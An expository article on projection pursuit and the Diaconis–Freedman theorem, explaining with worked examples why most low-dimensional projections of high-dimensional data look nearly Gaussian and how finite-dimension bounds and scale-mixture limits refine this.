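# Near-Gaussian random projections and the search for non-Gaussian directions

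## Projections, variance and the Gaussian distribution

Projection pursuit is a family of statistical methods for finding structure in data that has too many dimensions to draw. A computer tries many low-dimensional views of the data, scores each one, and keeps the views with the highest scores. In most versions of the method, the score measures how far a view departs from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. This is because, under fairly mild conditions, most views of high-dimensional data look close to Gaussian whatever structure the data has, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984. A data set can therefore contain clusters or outliers that almost no view of it reveals. Researchers who study neural networks now face the same difficulty, because the networks' internal states are lists of thousands of numbers.

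### Data clouds and projections

Suppose someone measures d quantities on each of n objects. Each object becomes a point with d coordinates, and the n points form a cloud in d-dimensional space. Stuetzle's encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit* uses 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them forged, with six measurements of each: the width, left and right heights, lower and upper margins, and diagonal of the inner box. Here n is 200 and d is 6. Statisticians of the 1980s mostly worked with clouds of about this dimension. In *What is Projection Pursuit?*, Jones and Sibson (1987) put the usual number of variables at between four and ten, and seldom above twenty.

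We can't see a six-dimensional cloud of points directly, but we can draw its shadow on a line. The line's direction is given by a vector u with d entries and length 1. For each data point x, we multiply every coordinate by the matching entry of u and add the products. This sum, the inner product u·x, is the position of the point's shadow on the line. The n data points give n such numbers, which together are the projection of the data onto u. A histogram of these numbers shows where the shadow is dense and where it is thin. If u has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, the projection is one of the original measurements. Other directions mix several measurements. Projecting onto two perpendicular directions gives two numbers per point, which can be drawn as a scatter plot.

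The histogram can change completely with the direction. Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), in *Projection Pursuit Methods for Data Analysis*, draw a flat cloud made of two clusters. Projected along (1, −1), the clusters separate. Projected along (1, 1), they land on top of each other and no structure is apparent. (Dividing either vector by √2 gives it length 1.)

In two dimensions, one can view a cloud of points from every direction by turning gradually through them all. Jones and Sibson note that the projection changes smoothly as the direction turns, so no sudden change is missed. This is also true in higher dimensions, but there are too many directions to cover. A direction in d dimensions has d − 1 angles, so at ten settings per angle, a two-dimensional cloud requires ten views and a ten-dimensional one requires a billion.

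### The Gaussian distribution and departures from it

A Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the density

f(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

About 68% of a Gaussian distribution's values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% lie within two. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance from the mean. A cloud of points in d dimensions is Gaussian if every projection of it is Gaussian. Its means and covariances then describe it completely. The covariances are the average products of pairs of coordinates after subtracting their means.

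The mean and variance of a projection determine the centre and width of its histogram, but not its shape. Statisticians describe the shape using higher powers of the standardised values, which are the original values minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation. The average of the cubes is the skewness, which is zero for any symmetric histogram and usually positive when a long tail runs to the right. The average of the fourth powers, minus 3, is the excess kurtosis. Subtracting 3 makes the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian zero, because the average fourth power of a standardised Gaussian is 3.

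A variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0. Its square and fourth power are always 1, so its variance is 1 and its excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible value. A projection that splits the data into two tight clusters of equal size has an excess kurtosis close to −2. A flat (uniform) distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

Excess kurtosis has no upper limit. Suppose a variable equals 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise equals +10 or −10 with equal chance. Its variance is 1, but its average fourth power is 100, all of it from one value in a hundred, so its excess kurtosis is 97. Kurtosis mainly reflects values far from the centre, because the fourth power of a small number is tiny and points near the centre add very little. People often mistakenly describe it as the peakedness of a histogram.

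A histogram can have zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis but takes only three values.

Entropy is a stricter measure. For a density f it is −∫ f log f, and it is large when the values are spread out and hard to predict. Among all distributions of a given variance, only the Gaussian has the largest entropy. At variance 1, with natural logarithms, its entropy is ½ log(2πe), or about 1.419. A uniform distribution of the same variance has 1.242, and a Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves back to back, has 1.347. The shortfall from the Gaussian value, called negentropy, is about 0.18 for the uniform and 0.07 for the Laplace. By excess kurtosis, however, the Laplace is farther from Gaussian, at 3 compared with −1.2 for the uniform,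 so the ranking depends on the measure. Entropy is also harder to compute from data, because it requires an estimate of the density. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, warns that estimates from finite samples can be severely biased.

Gaussian distributions are common because sums of many independent terms tend toward them. The central limit theorem states that the sum of k independent draws from any single distribution with finite variance, once shifted to mean 0 and scaled to variance 1, approaches a Gaussian as k grows. The excess kurtosis of the sum, which is 0 for a Gaussian, equals that of the original distribution divided by k: −2 for one fair coin, −0.2 for the total of ten coins and −0.02 for a hundred. Versions of the theorem for terms with different distributions require that no small group of terms dominates the sum. A projection is a weighted sum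 of d coordinates, so it might look Gaussian for a similar reason, but the classical theorem does not guarantee this because the coordinates of real data are rarely independent.

### Principal components and whitening

The simplest way to score a direction is by the variance of its projection. If Σ is the d × d covariance matrix of the coordinates, the variance along u is uᵀΣu. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the largest variance, then the one with the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue, so they can be computed with standard linear algebra, without any search. Jones and Sibson treat PCA as a kind of projection pursuit with variance as its score. They also call it "something of a blunt instrument", because it works only where the directions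 of large variation happen to be the structured ones.

The directions of largest variance sometimes reveal structure in the data. In Stuetzle's banknote data, the first two principal components clearly separate the genuine notes from the forged ones. A search for non-Gaussian views, which did not use the labels, then suggested that the forged notes fall into two groups. This division was not apparent from the principal components.

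In his other example, PCA failed outright. He took two well-separated clusters in a plane, added eight coordinates of Gaussian noise, and rotated the ten-dimensional cloud at random. The clusters weren't visible in any of the 45 scatter plots of pairs of coordinates or in the plot of the first two principal components, but a search for non-Gaussian views found them.

A two-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose the first coordinate of each point is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second is an independent Gaussian with variance 9. The points form two long parallel stripes. The variance along the stripes is nine times the variance between them, so the first principal component runs along the stripes, and the projection onto it is Gaussian. Recording the second coordinate in units thirty times larger reduces its variance to 0.01. The first principal component then becomes the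 direction that separates the stripes, even though only the units of one measurement have changed.

Whitening, or sphering, removes this dependence on scale. It centres the data, rotates it so that the axes lie along the principal components, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has variance 1 and no two are correlated, so the covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. The division is impossible if some direction has zero variance, which always happens when the number of points n is no larger than d. Jones and Sibson whiten first because, they argue, PCA has already extracted the information in the scales and a second method should not duplicate it.

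Variance is useless as a score on whitened data because it equals uᵀIu = uᵀu = 1 along every unit vector u. Whitening also doesn't pick out a preferred set of axes. If z is whitened data and Q is a rotation, the covariance of Qz is QIQᵀ = I, so the rotated data is also white. In *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) write every whitening matrix as W = QΣ^(−1/2), where Q can be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). They compare five common choices, including one that keeps the new variables as close as possible to the old ones and another that concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few new variables. The choice doesn't matter for projection pursuit, since all five give the same cloud in a different orientation and therefore the same collection of histograms.

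The size of this ambiguity matters for independent component analysis (ICA), which models data as a linear mixture of independent sources and tries to undo the mixing. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as "only half ICA". An unknown d × d mixing matrix has d² free parameters, and whitening leaves an orthogonal matrix with d(d − 1)/2 of them. In two dimensions this is a single angle, and in ten dimensions it is 45 parameters out of 100.

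The other half has to come from statistics of higher order than the variance. Shlens describes whitened data as rotationally symmetric, like a sphere, but this holds only for its covariance. The two stripes, once whitened, have a first coordinate of ±1 and a second that is Gaussian with variance 1, and they are still two stripes. Project them onto a direction at angle θ to the first axis. The variance is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 at every angle. The excess kurtosis is −2cos⁴θ:

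| Angle from the split | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −2 |
| 30° | 1 | −1.125 |
| 45° | 1 | −0.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 |

The signal is strongest along the direction of the split and, because of the fourth power, weakens quickly away from it. A projection 45 degrees from that direction keeps only a quarter of the signal.

According to *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026), directions of large excess kurtosis may reveal clusters, outliers or rare extreme events that an analysis of covariance misses. The paper also mentions a model in which kurtosis is equal in all directions, so kurtosis, like variance, can fail to distinguish them. If the whitened cloud is Gaussian, it is rotationally symmetric, and no statistic of any order can distinguish its directions.

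### The origin of projection pursuit

Joseph Kruskal proposed in 1969 to look for structure by searching for the projection that maximised an "index of condensation", and he returned to the idea in 1972. The name "projection pursuit" came out of a different project, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. The statistician John Tukey spent four months there in early 1972 and, with the programmer Mary Anne Fisherkeller, built a system called PRIM-9 for looking at data on a screen (Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey, 1974, *PRIM-9*). The letters stand for picturing, rotation, isolation and masking, and the 9 is the largest number of dimensions. An operator could step through all 36 pairs of coordinates by pushing buttons, and could hold down another button to rotate a hidden coordinate into view. The rotation began slowly and accelerated. Releasing the button and pressing it again reversed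 the motion, so an operator who had overshot a promising view could return to it slowly. Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey called this activity "manual projection pursuit".

Friedman and Stuetzle, in *John W. Tukey's Work on Interactive Graphics*, recall that PRIM-9 users grew frustrated when interesting new views were slow to appear. PRIM-9 therefore also had an automatic search, which started from the view on the screen, adjusted it step by step until a numerical index reached its first maximum, and then returned control to the operator. Jerome Friedman and Tukey published the method in *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* (1974), which Jones and Sibson credit as the source of the name "projection pursuit".

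Friedman and Tukey had noticed that researchers at the display tended to stop at views where many points lay very close together while the cloud as a whole stayed spread out, so they wrote an index that rewarded both. Their index did not involve the Gaussian distribution, which became the standard of comparison in the 1980s, when Huber (1985), in *Projection Pursuit*, and Jones and Sibson independently gave the method a theoretical framework. Jones and Sibson suspected that statisticians had been slow to adopt the method because it looked ad hoc. Tukey had little sympathy for the formal treatment, which he thought distracted from the primary goal of finding interesting views of the data.

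## Why most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian

Interesting views were slow to appear even in PRIM-9's nine dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, someone who picks views at random will almost never see one. Diaconis and Freedman explained why with a theorem in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984). Statisticians now call this the Diaconis–Freedman effect, and Dümbgen's *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (2024) describes it as a well-known problem for anyone who looks for structure in low-dimensional projections.

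Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, recounts that V. N. Sudakov had already shown in 1978 that most one-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional distribution are close to each other. Diaconis and Freedman then gave conditions under which most of them are close to a single Gaussian.

### The theorem and its two conditions

The theorem concerns a sequence of data sets in which the number of points n and the dimension d both grow without limit. Each data set is a fixed list of points x₁, …, xₙ, which need not be a random sample from anything. Suppose there is a number σ² > 0 such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

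- **Lengths:** the share of points with | |xⱼ|² − σ²d | > εd tends to 0.
- **Angles:** the share of pairs with |xⱼ·xₖ| > εd tends to 0.

If we project the data onto a direction u drawn uniformly from the sphere, then by the theorem the distribution of the n projected values tends to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², "weakly in probability". This means that, for any bounded continuous function f and any fixed tolerance, the average of f over the projected values is within the tolerance of its average under the Gaussian, except on a share of directions that tends to 0. Every data set in the sequence may have exceptional directions, as long as the part of the sphere they occupy vanishes in the limit.

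The length condition puts nearly all points at a distance of about σ√d from the origin. The cosine of the angle between two such points is about xⱼ·xₖ/(σ²d), so the angle condition makes nearly every pair almost perpendicular. High-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, whereas three dimensions have room for only three mutually perpendicular ones. Two directions drawn at random in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which at d = 1,000 puts them within about two degrees of a right angle.

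The angle condition also implies that the data are roughly centred. The average of xⱼ·xₖ over all pairs equals the squared length of the mean, so if the mean's length were comparable to √d, many pairs would be far from perpendicular.

Whitening guarantees the angle condition. For data with mean zero, the average of (xⱼ·xₖ)² over all pairs equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ. After whitening, every eigenvalue is 1, so the sum is d. A typical inner product is then about √d, far below d, and at most a fraction 1/(ε²d) of pairs have an inner product larger than εd in absolute value. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1%. However, whitening does not equalise the lengths of the data vectors. Where the lengths differ substantially, the typical projection is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths.

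Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that Diaconis and Freedman's conditions on lengths and angles are also necessary for most projections to approach a single Gaussian. They then applied the conditions to a rotated cloud whose original coordinates were independent copies of one variable with different means and scales. The mean vector must be short compared with √d, the average variance must approach a limit, and no single coordinate may hold a fixed share of the total variance. Nothing else about the variable's shape matters, so it could take two values or a thousand.

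### Where the randomness comes from

A projection is the sum u₁x₁ + … + u_d x_d, where the xᵢ are the coordinates of one data point and the uᵢ are weights. In the usual central limit theorem, the xᵢ are random and independent and the weights are fixed. Diaconis and Freedman instead fixed the data and drew the weights at random. The coordinates can therefore depend very strongly on one another.

Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, give the example of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of the triangle and the tetrahedron. In d dimensions it has d + 1 corners, the fewest points that can span the space. All but one lie on the coordinate axes, at distance √d from the origin. Each of these has only one nonzero coordinate, so the coordinates are very far from independent. Yet all the corners are equally far from the simplex's centre, and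 any two are almost perpendicular as seen from it. Dasgupta and colleagues projected the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex onto a random plane and printed the result beside 1,001 draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian, leaving the reader to guess which plot was which.

They found a similar effect in real data, using images of handwritten 1s, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the consonant "s". Typical two-dimensional projections of each dataset looked like mixtures of Gaussians of different widths, while projections onto the top two principal components showed signs of other shapes.

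### The projection of one point

The proof fixes a point x and lets the direction vary as a random unit vector u. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of u, so we can assume x lies on the first axis. The projection u·x then equals |x|u₁, where u₁ is the first entry of u, so we need to find the distribution of u₁.

The unit vectors whose first entry equals h form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − h²). Its surface shrinks like a high power of that radius, so in high dimensions even a modest h leaves very little surface. Boaz Klartag's lecture notes, *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions* (2026), give the density of √d·u₁ as

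c(1 − t²/d)^((d−3)/2) for |t| ≤ √d,

where the constant c differs from 1/√(2π) by an amount of order 1/d. For large d, log(1 − t²/d) is close to −t²/d. Multiplying by (d − 3)/2 gives approximately −t²/2, so the density approaches the Gaussian exp(−t²/2)/√(2π).

In three dimensions the exponent is zero and u₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. In d dimensions the excess kurtosis of u₁ is −6/(d + 2), which is −1.2 at d = 3 (the value for any uniform distribution), −0.5 at d = 10, and about −0.006 at d = 1,000.

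Mathematicians often call the Gaussian limit Poincaré's lemma. Klartag reports that Diaconis and Freedman searched Poincaré's writings for it without success, and found it in a 1914 book by Émile Borel, in connection with the kinetic theory of gases. Meckes credits Borel with a rigorous proof in 1906.

### From one point to a histogram

The one-point result describes where a single point lands as the direction changes, whereas a histogram shows where many points land along a single direction. The two distributions can be completely different. If all n points sit at the same place x, the histogram along every direction is a single spike. The spike's position follows a near-Gaussian distribution over many random directions, but no individual histogram looks Gaussian. Dümbgen and Zerial therefore stress that the theorem is more than a consequence of Poincaré's lemma. It also requires the angle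 condition, which rules out this example.

We can see how two points project onto the same random direction by building the direction from Gaussian values. If g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian values, then u = g/|g| is uniform on the unit sphere. Since |g| is very close to √d when d is large, u·x is very close to g·x/√d. For two points x and y, g·x/√d and g·y/√d are jointly Gaussian, with variances |x|²/d and |y|²/d and covariance x·y/d.

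The length condition makes both variances close to σ². The angle condition makes the covariance close to zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So knowing the projection of x barely helps us predict the projection of y.

In the simplest case, we record only which side of zero each point falls on. A random projection puts two points separated by an angle of α degrees on the same side with probability 1 − α/180. This probability is 2/3 at 60 degrees, 0.511 at 88 degrees, and exactly 1/2 at 90 degrees, the same as the chance that two tosses of a fair coin match.

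The rest of the proof is a variance calculation. For a fixed interval, let F(u) be the share of the n points whose projections onto u fall inside it, and let G be the probability that a Gaussian with variance σ² assigns to the interval. Averaged over all directions, F(u) is close to G, because the projection of each point of the right length falls in the interval with probability about G. F(u)² is the share of pairs of points whose projections both fall in the interval. For almost perpendicular pairs, these two events are nearly independent, so the average of F(u)² over all directions is close to G². The variance of F(u) across directions is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which is about G² − G² = 0.

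The share of points in the interval has almost no variance across directions, so it is close to G for most of them. Repeating the argument for a fine grid of intervals covers the whole histogram. Dümbgen and Zerial trace the technique of using two independent points to a 1952 paper by Wassily Hoeffding on randomisation tests.

If the data are d points, one on each positive coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin, then the share of their projections onto a random direction u that land to the right of zero is the share of positive entries in u. The signs of those entries behave like d independent fair coin flips, so this share has a standard deviation of 1/(2√d), or 0.005 at d = 10,000. For about 95% of directions, between 49% and 51% of the points therefore land to the right of zero.

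### The corners of a cube

The cube shows how different the exceptional directions can be from the typical ones. Its corners are the points whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1, so they all have length √d. The inner product of two random corners is a sum of d independent signs, typically of size √d, so nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular and the theorem applies.

Along a coordinate axis, the projection takes only the values +1 and −1, half the time each, so its excess kurtosis is −2. For a general direction u, the projection is Σuᵢxᵢ. When we expand its fourth power and average over the corners, every term with an odd power of some xᵢ vanishes. What remains is

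Σuᵢ⁴ + 3Σ_{i≠j} uᵢ²uⱼ² = 3(Σuᵢ²)² − 2Σuᵢ⁴ = 3 − 2Σuᵢ⁴,

where the last step uses the fact that u has length 1. The variance is also 1, so the excess kurtosis is −2Σuᵢ⁴. The two stripes of the previous section, with their excess kurtosis of −2cos⁴θ, had only one such split coordinate. The cube has d of them.

Excess kurtosis quickly approaches zero as a direction's weight is spread over more coordinates. A direction halfway between two axes has an excess kurtosis of −1. For a random direction, Klartag computes that the average of Σuᵢ⁴ is 3/(d + 2) by comparing the random unit vector with a Gaussian one. The average excess kurtosis is therefore −6/(d + 2), or about −0.006 at d = 1,000.

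No real data set could include all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners of that cube, but a large random sample of them also satisfies the conditions with high probability, as Dümbgen and Zerial show for distributions in general. Sampling error then hides the small remaining departure from a Gaussian. With 10,000 sampled corners, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about 0.05, eight times its average deviation from zero.

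Along the long diagonal, where all entries of u are equal, the excess kurtosis is −2/d, even closer to zero than for a typical direction. But the projection takes only d + 1 values, and 2.5% of the corners project to the central value when d = 1,000. Klartag notes that the Gaussian approximation has an error of order 1/√d for a cube's corners, but of order 1/d along typical directions for a solid cube filled evenly with points.

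### The chance of finding an axis

A random projection of the cube reveals the structure only if its direction is close to an axis. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) bounds how often this happens. For a fixed unit vector v in d dimensions, the fraction of unit vectors u with u·v ≥ ε is at most exp(−dε²/2). The proof compares volumes. For ε up to 1/√2, the cone joining this cap to the centre fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − ε²), whose volume is (1 − ε²)^(d/2) times the unit ball's volume.

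Unit vectors within 60 degrees of v have an inner product with v of at least 1/2, so they make up at most a fraction exp(−d/8) of all directions. Including the directions within 60 degrees of −v doubles the bound to 2 exp(−d/8).

| Dimension d | Average excess kurtosis along a random direction | Upper bound on the share of directions within 60° of a given axis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.57 |
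| 100 | −0.059 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | −0.006 | 10⁻⁵⁴ |

In ten dimensions the bound is loose and the true share is about 12%, so a few dozen random directions would probably include one close to any given axis. Statisticians in the 1980s, who worked with a handful of variables, could have found such structure by luck. At d = 1,000 random search is useless, and the bound still overstates the share. Using (3/4)^(d/2) from Ball's proof instead of exp(−d/8) lowers the bound to about 10⁻⁶².

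Searching for any of the cube's d axes is not much easier than searching for a particular one. Since Σuᵢ⁴ is never larger than the largest uᵢ², a projection can have an excess kurtosis below −0.5 only if some entry of u exceeds 1/2 in size, which puts u within 60 degrees of an axis. Adding up the bounds for all thousand axes shows that at most about 10⁻⁵¹ of directions are that close to one. A computer that tested a billion random directions every second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of finding such a direction.

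The cross-polytope is even more extreme along its axes. It has 2d corners, two on each axis, at distance √d on either side of the origin. Along an axis, all but two of the corners project to zero, and the excess kurtosis is d − 3, or 997 at d = 1,000. Along a random direction u, the corners project to √d·uᵢ and −√d·uᵢ, so the histogram shows the entries of u and their negatives, scaled by √d. Those entries look like Gaussian draws, and the average excess kurtosis is again −6/(d + 2). Along a random direction, a shape with heavy-tailed axes therefore looks almost the same as one with two-point axes.

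### Bounds for a finite number of dimensions

The Diaconis–Freedman theorem describes a limit, so it gives no guarantee for any particular n and d. Elizabeth Meckes proved bounds for finite n and d in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) and extended them to projections onto several dimensions the following year.

Her bounds depend on a few properties of the data. Let σ² be the average of |xᵢ|²/d, and let A be the average of | |xᵢ|²/σ² − d |, which is zero when all points have the same length. Let B be the largest mean square of any one-dimensional projection. For centred data this is the variance of the first principal component, and for whitened data it is 1. B is at least σ²d/n, so it stays bounded only if the number of points n is at least a constant multiple of the dimension d.

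We can compare a projection with a Gaussian using a test function f whose values lie between −1 and 1 and whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. Let M(u) be the average of f over the points projected onto the direction u. Turning the direction from u to u′ moves the projected points by an average distance of at most √B·|u − u′|, so M changes by at most that much. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function that changes this slowly is nearly constant, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Klartag explains it by noting that if a set covers half of the sphere, nearly all of the rest lies within a distance of order 1/√d of the set's boundary. If that set is the half where M is below its median, then M is only slightly above the median on nearly all of the other half.

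For one test function chosen in advance, Meckes obtains the following. The share of directions on which M(u) differs by more than ε from its average over all directions is at most

√(π/2)·exp(−dε²/(32B)), provided that ε > 2π√(B/d).

The overall average lies within σ(A + 2)/(d − 1) of the Gaussian value. With d = 10,001, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the share is about 0.055. If the points also have equal lengths and σ = 1, the overall average differs from the Gaussian value by at most 0.0002. Then, for at least 94% of directions, the test function's average is within about 0.1 of the Gaussian value. At d = 1,000, the inequality does not apply to an error of 0.1 because ε must exceed about 0.2. At d = 100,000, the bound falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

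A fixed test function may not detect a departure from the Gaussian that another would. The bounded-Lipschitz distance is a stricter measure because it takes the largest gap between the two averages over all such test functions. It is harder to control, since the worst test function may differ from one direction to another, and the resulting guarantees are much weaker. At d = 10,001 and B = 1, the conditions of Meckes's one-dimensional bound require ε to be at least about 2.05 and at most 1. No ε satisfies both, so the bound gives no information. Allowing ε above 1 would not help, because the distance never exceeds 2.

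In her follow-up paper's version, the share of directions with a distance above ε is at most √(π/2)·exp(−dε²/(128B)). For one-dimensional projections, this requires ε to be at least 2CB/d^(2/13), plus a small term, where C is an unspecified constant greater than 1. Even if C were 1, the smallest permitted ε at d = 10,001 and B = 1 would be nearly 0.49. An ε of 0.1 would require about 290 million dimensions.

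These bounds are weak because they must hold for every data set with the given A and B, including the worst. Actual projections may be much closer to Gaussian than the bounds suggest. For the cube, the direct calculation gives an average excess kurtosis of −0.006 at d = 1,000, where the general bounds guarantee almost nothing.

Meckes also uses the bounded-Lipschitz result to estimate how long a random search must run. If independent tries each succeed with probability q, the first success takes 1/q tries on average, so an upper bound on q gives a lower bound on the expected wait. By the follow-up paper's inequality, the expected number of random directions needed to find one with a distance above ε is at least √(2/π)·exp(dε²/(128B)), provided ε is large enough for the inequality to apply. This bound grows exponentially with the dimension d. For a single test function, with an error of 0.1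 and B = 1, the expected wait is at least 18 tries at d = 10,001 and about 3 × 10¹³ at d = 100,000. These waiting times apply only to directions chosen independently and uniformly. A search that adjusts each direction to raise its score can find non-Gaussian views much sooner, and can find them even in pure noise.

### Projections onto more than one dimension

A scatter plot shows two dimensions at once, and a computer can analyse many more. Dümbgen and Zerial prove that, as d grows, a typical projection onto any fixed number k of perpendicular random directions still looks like a k-dimensional Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. A k-dimensional view includes all the one-dimensional views within it, so it can reveal more. As k increases, the projections must eventually stop looking Gaussian, because at k = d the projection is the original data, rotated.

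In her 2009 paper, Meckes lets k grow with d. Apart from a small correction, her bound on the average bounded-Lipschitz distance is C^k·B/d^(2/(9k+4)). For this bound to tend to zero, (2/(9k + 4))·log d must outgrow k·log C, so k must grow more slowly than √(log d). Some statements of the result give a limit of order log d instead. In *Projections of probability distributions* (2011), Meckes attributes that claim in the 2009 paper's abstract to a misprint.

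The 2011 paper improves the limit to k < 2·log d/log log d and proves that no better general limit is possible for this distance. If B is at most 1, A grows no faster than √d, and k = δ·log d/log log d for a constant δ below 2, then most projections approach a Gaussian. If δ is above 2, some data sets that satisfy the same conditions on A and B have no near-Gaussian k-dimensional projections.

The counterexample is the cross-polytope. Suppose we project its 2d corners onto any k-dimensional subspace and choose a test function that equals 1 at each projected corner and falls steadily to 0 at distance 1 from the nearest one. The function's average over the projected corners is 1. Its average under a Gaussian is at most the total probability of the unit balls around those corners. A k-dimensional Gaussian is so spread out that each ball holds very little probability, and the amount shrinks faster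 than exponentially as k grows. At d = 10,000 and k = 14, all 20,000 balls together hold at most about 3% of the probability, so the Gaussian average is at most about 0.03. This holds for every 14-dimensional subspace, even though a typical one-dimensional projection of the same corners is close to Gaussian.

Stronger assumptions about the data allow projections onto many more dimensions. Klartag showed that k can grow like a small fixed power of d if the distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Uniform distributions on solid convex bodies are log-concave. For a point drawn uniformly from a sphere, k can be larger still. Diaconis and Freedman proved that any k of the point's coordinates, suitably scaled, are jointly close to Gaussian as long as k is small compared with d, a result described in *Excheangeability and irreducible rotational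 invariance* (2023).

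## When typical projections are not Gaussian

The effect on projections depends on which condition of the Diaconis–Freedman theorem fails. If the points have different lengths but nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular, most random directions give nearly the same non-Gaussian histogram. If many pairs are far from perpendicular, the histogram can change from one random direction to the next, so no single distribution is typical.

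Dümbgen and Zerial proved this in a theorem that covers limits of any shape. Let X and Y be independent draws from the data. As d grows, most projections approach one common distribution if and only if X·Y/d tends to 0 and the distribution of |X|²/d approaches a fixed distribution R. The common limit is a scale mixture of Gaussians, which we sample by drawing a variance v from R and then a value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. It is a single Gaussian only when R puts all its probability on one value, which is the length condition of the original theorem.

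### Points of different lengths

Points far from the origin tend to project farther from zero than points near it, because the projection of a point x onto a random direction has variance |x|²/d, where d is the dimension. If nearly all pairs of points are almost perpendicular, the histogram of projections therefore combines Gaussians of different widths, each weighted by the fraction of points at the corresponding distance from the origin.

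Dümbgen and Zerial give an example in which each coordinate independently equals √d with probability λ/d and 0 otherwise. The number of nonzero coordinates equals |X|²/d and, for large d, follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If λ = 1, about 37% of the points are at the origin and project to zero along every direction. The projections of another 37% follow a Gaussian with variance 1, those of 18% follow one with variance 2, and so on. Their result that rotated clouds with independent coordinates look Gaussian doesn't apply here, because the distribution of each coordinate changes with d.

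Dasgupta and colleagues proved a version for finite d that also covers projections onto k dimensions. For nearly all random projections, the share of points in any ball (an interval, if k = 1) differs from the mixture's share by at most about

(E·k²/d)^(1/4),

up to logarithmic factors and unspecified constants. Here E is the eccentricity of the data, λ_max/σ_ε². The numerator is the largest variance along any direction. The denominator uses a width σ_ε chosen so that at most a fraction ε of the points have |x|/√d below it, where ε is the permitted error. Eccentricity is therefore large if one direction has far more variance than the others, or if many points crowd around the origin. It equals 1 for the corners of the simplex, the cube and the cross-polytope. Ignoring the constants, the bound for a one-dimensional projection with E = 1 is 0.1 at d = 10,000.

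A mixture can also fit better than a single Gaussian when the coordinates are heavy-tailed. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2017), in *Berry-Esseen Bounds for typical weighted sums*, consider independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite variance. They show that the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a projection and the mixture, averaged over directions, is at most a constant times √(log d/d), even if the coordinates have infinite kurtosis.

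For whitened data, *Asymptotic Expansions and two-sided Bounds in Randomized Central Limit Theorems* (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2023) bounds the average gap between a projection's distribution and a single Gaussian by a constant times (1 + s)·log d/√d, where s² is the variance of |X|² divided by d. Gaussian data has s² = 2, so the bound shrinks as d grows. But if |X|² varies by a fixed fraction of d, s grows like √d and the bound becomes too large to be informative.

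Dümbgen and Zerial show that when points vary in length, the sampling errors of different projections of the same sample also share a common component, which disappears when all the points have about the same length. For example, if a sample happens to contain too many long points, every random projection of it has tails that are too heavy. Heavy tails in ten random projections are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence that the population has heavy tails.

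### The average excess kurtosis

For whitened data, a short calculation gives the average excess kurtosis over all directions. For a point x and a random direction u, u·x is distributed like |x|u₁, where u₁ is the first entry of u. Since Σuᵢ⁴ averages 3/(d + 2), u₁⁴ averages 3/(d(d + 2)). Averaging over the data as well gives a mean fourth power of 3E|X|⁴/(d(d + 2)), where E now denotes an average over the points. Every projection of whitened data has mean 0 and variance 1, so subtracting 3 gives the average excess kurtosis:

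3[E|X|⁴/(d(d + 2)) − 1].

The quantity E|X|⁴ is known as Mardia's kurtosis, and it equals d(d + 2) for Gaussian data. *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* notes that this single number does not retain the separate contributions of different directions. Because whitened data has E|X|² = d, we can also write the average excess kurtosis as

3[Var(|X|²) − 2d]/(d(d + 2)).

At large d this is about three times the variance of |X|²/d. It depends only on the lengths of the points.

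Suppose half the points have squared length 0.5d and the other half 1.5d. Then E|X|⁴ = (0.25 + 2.25)d²/2 = 1.25d², and the average excess kurtosis is close to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 for large d. The histogram along a typical direction is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.71 and 1.22. About 0.7% of its values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

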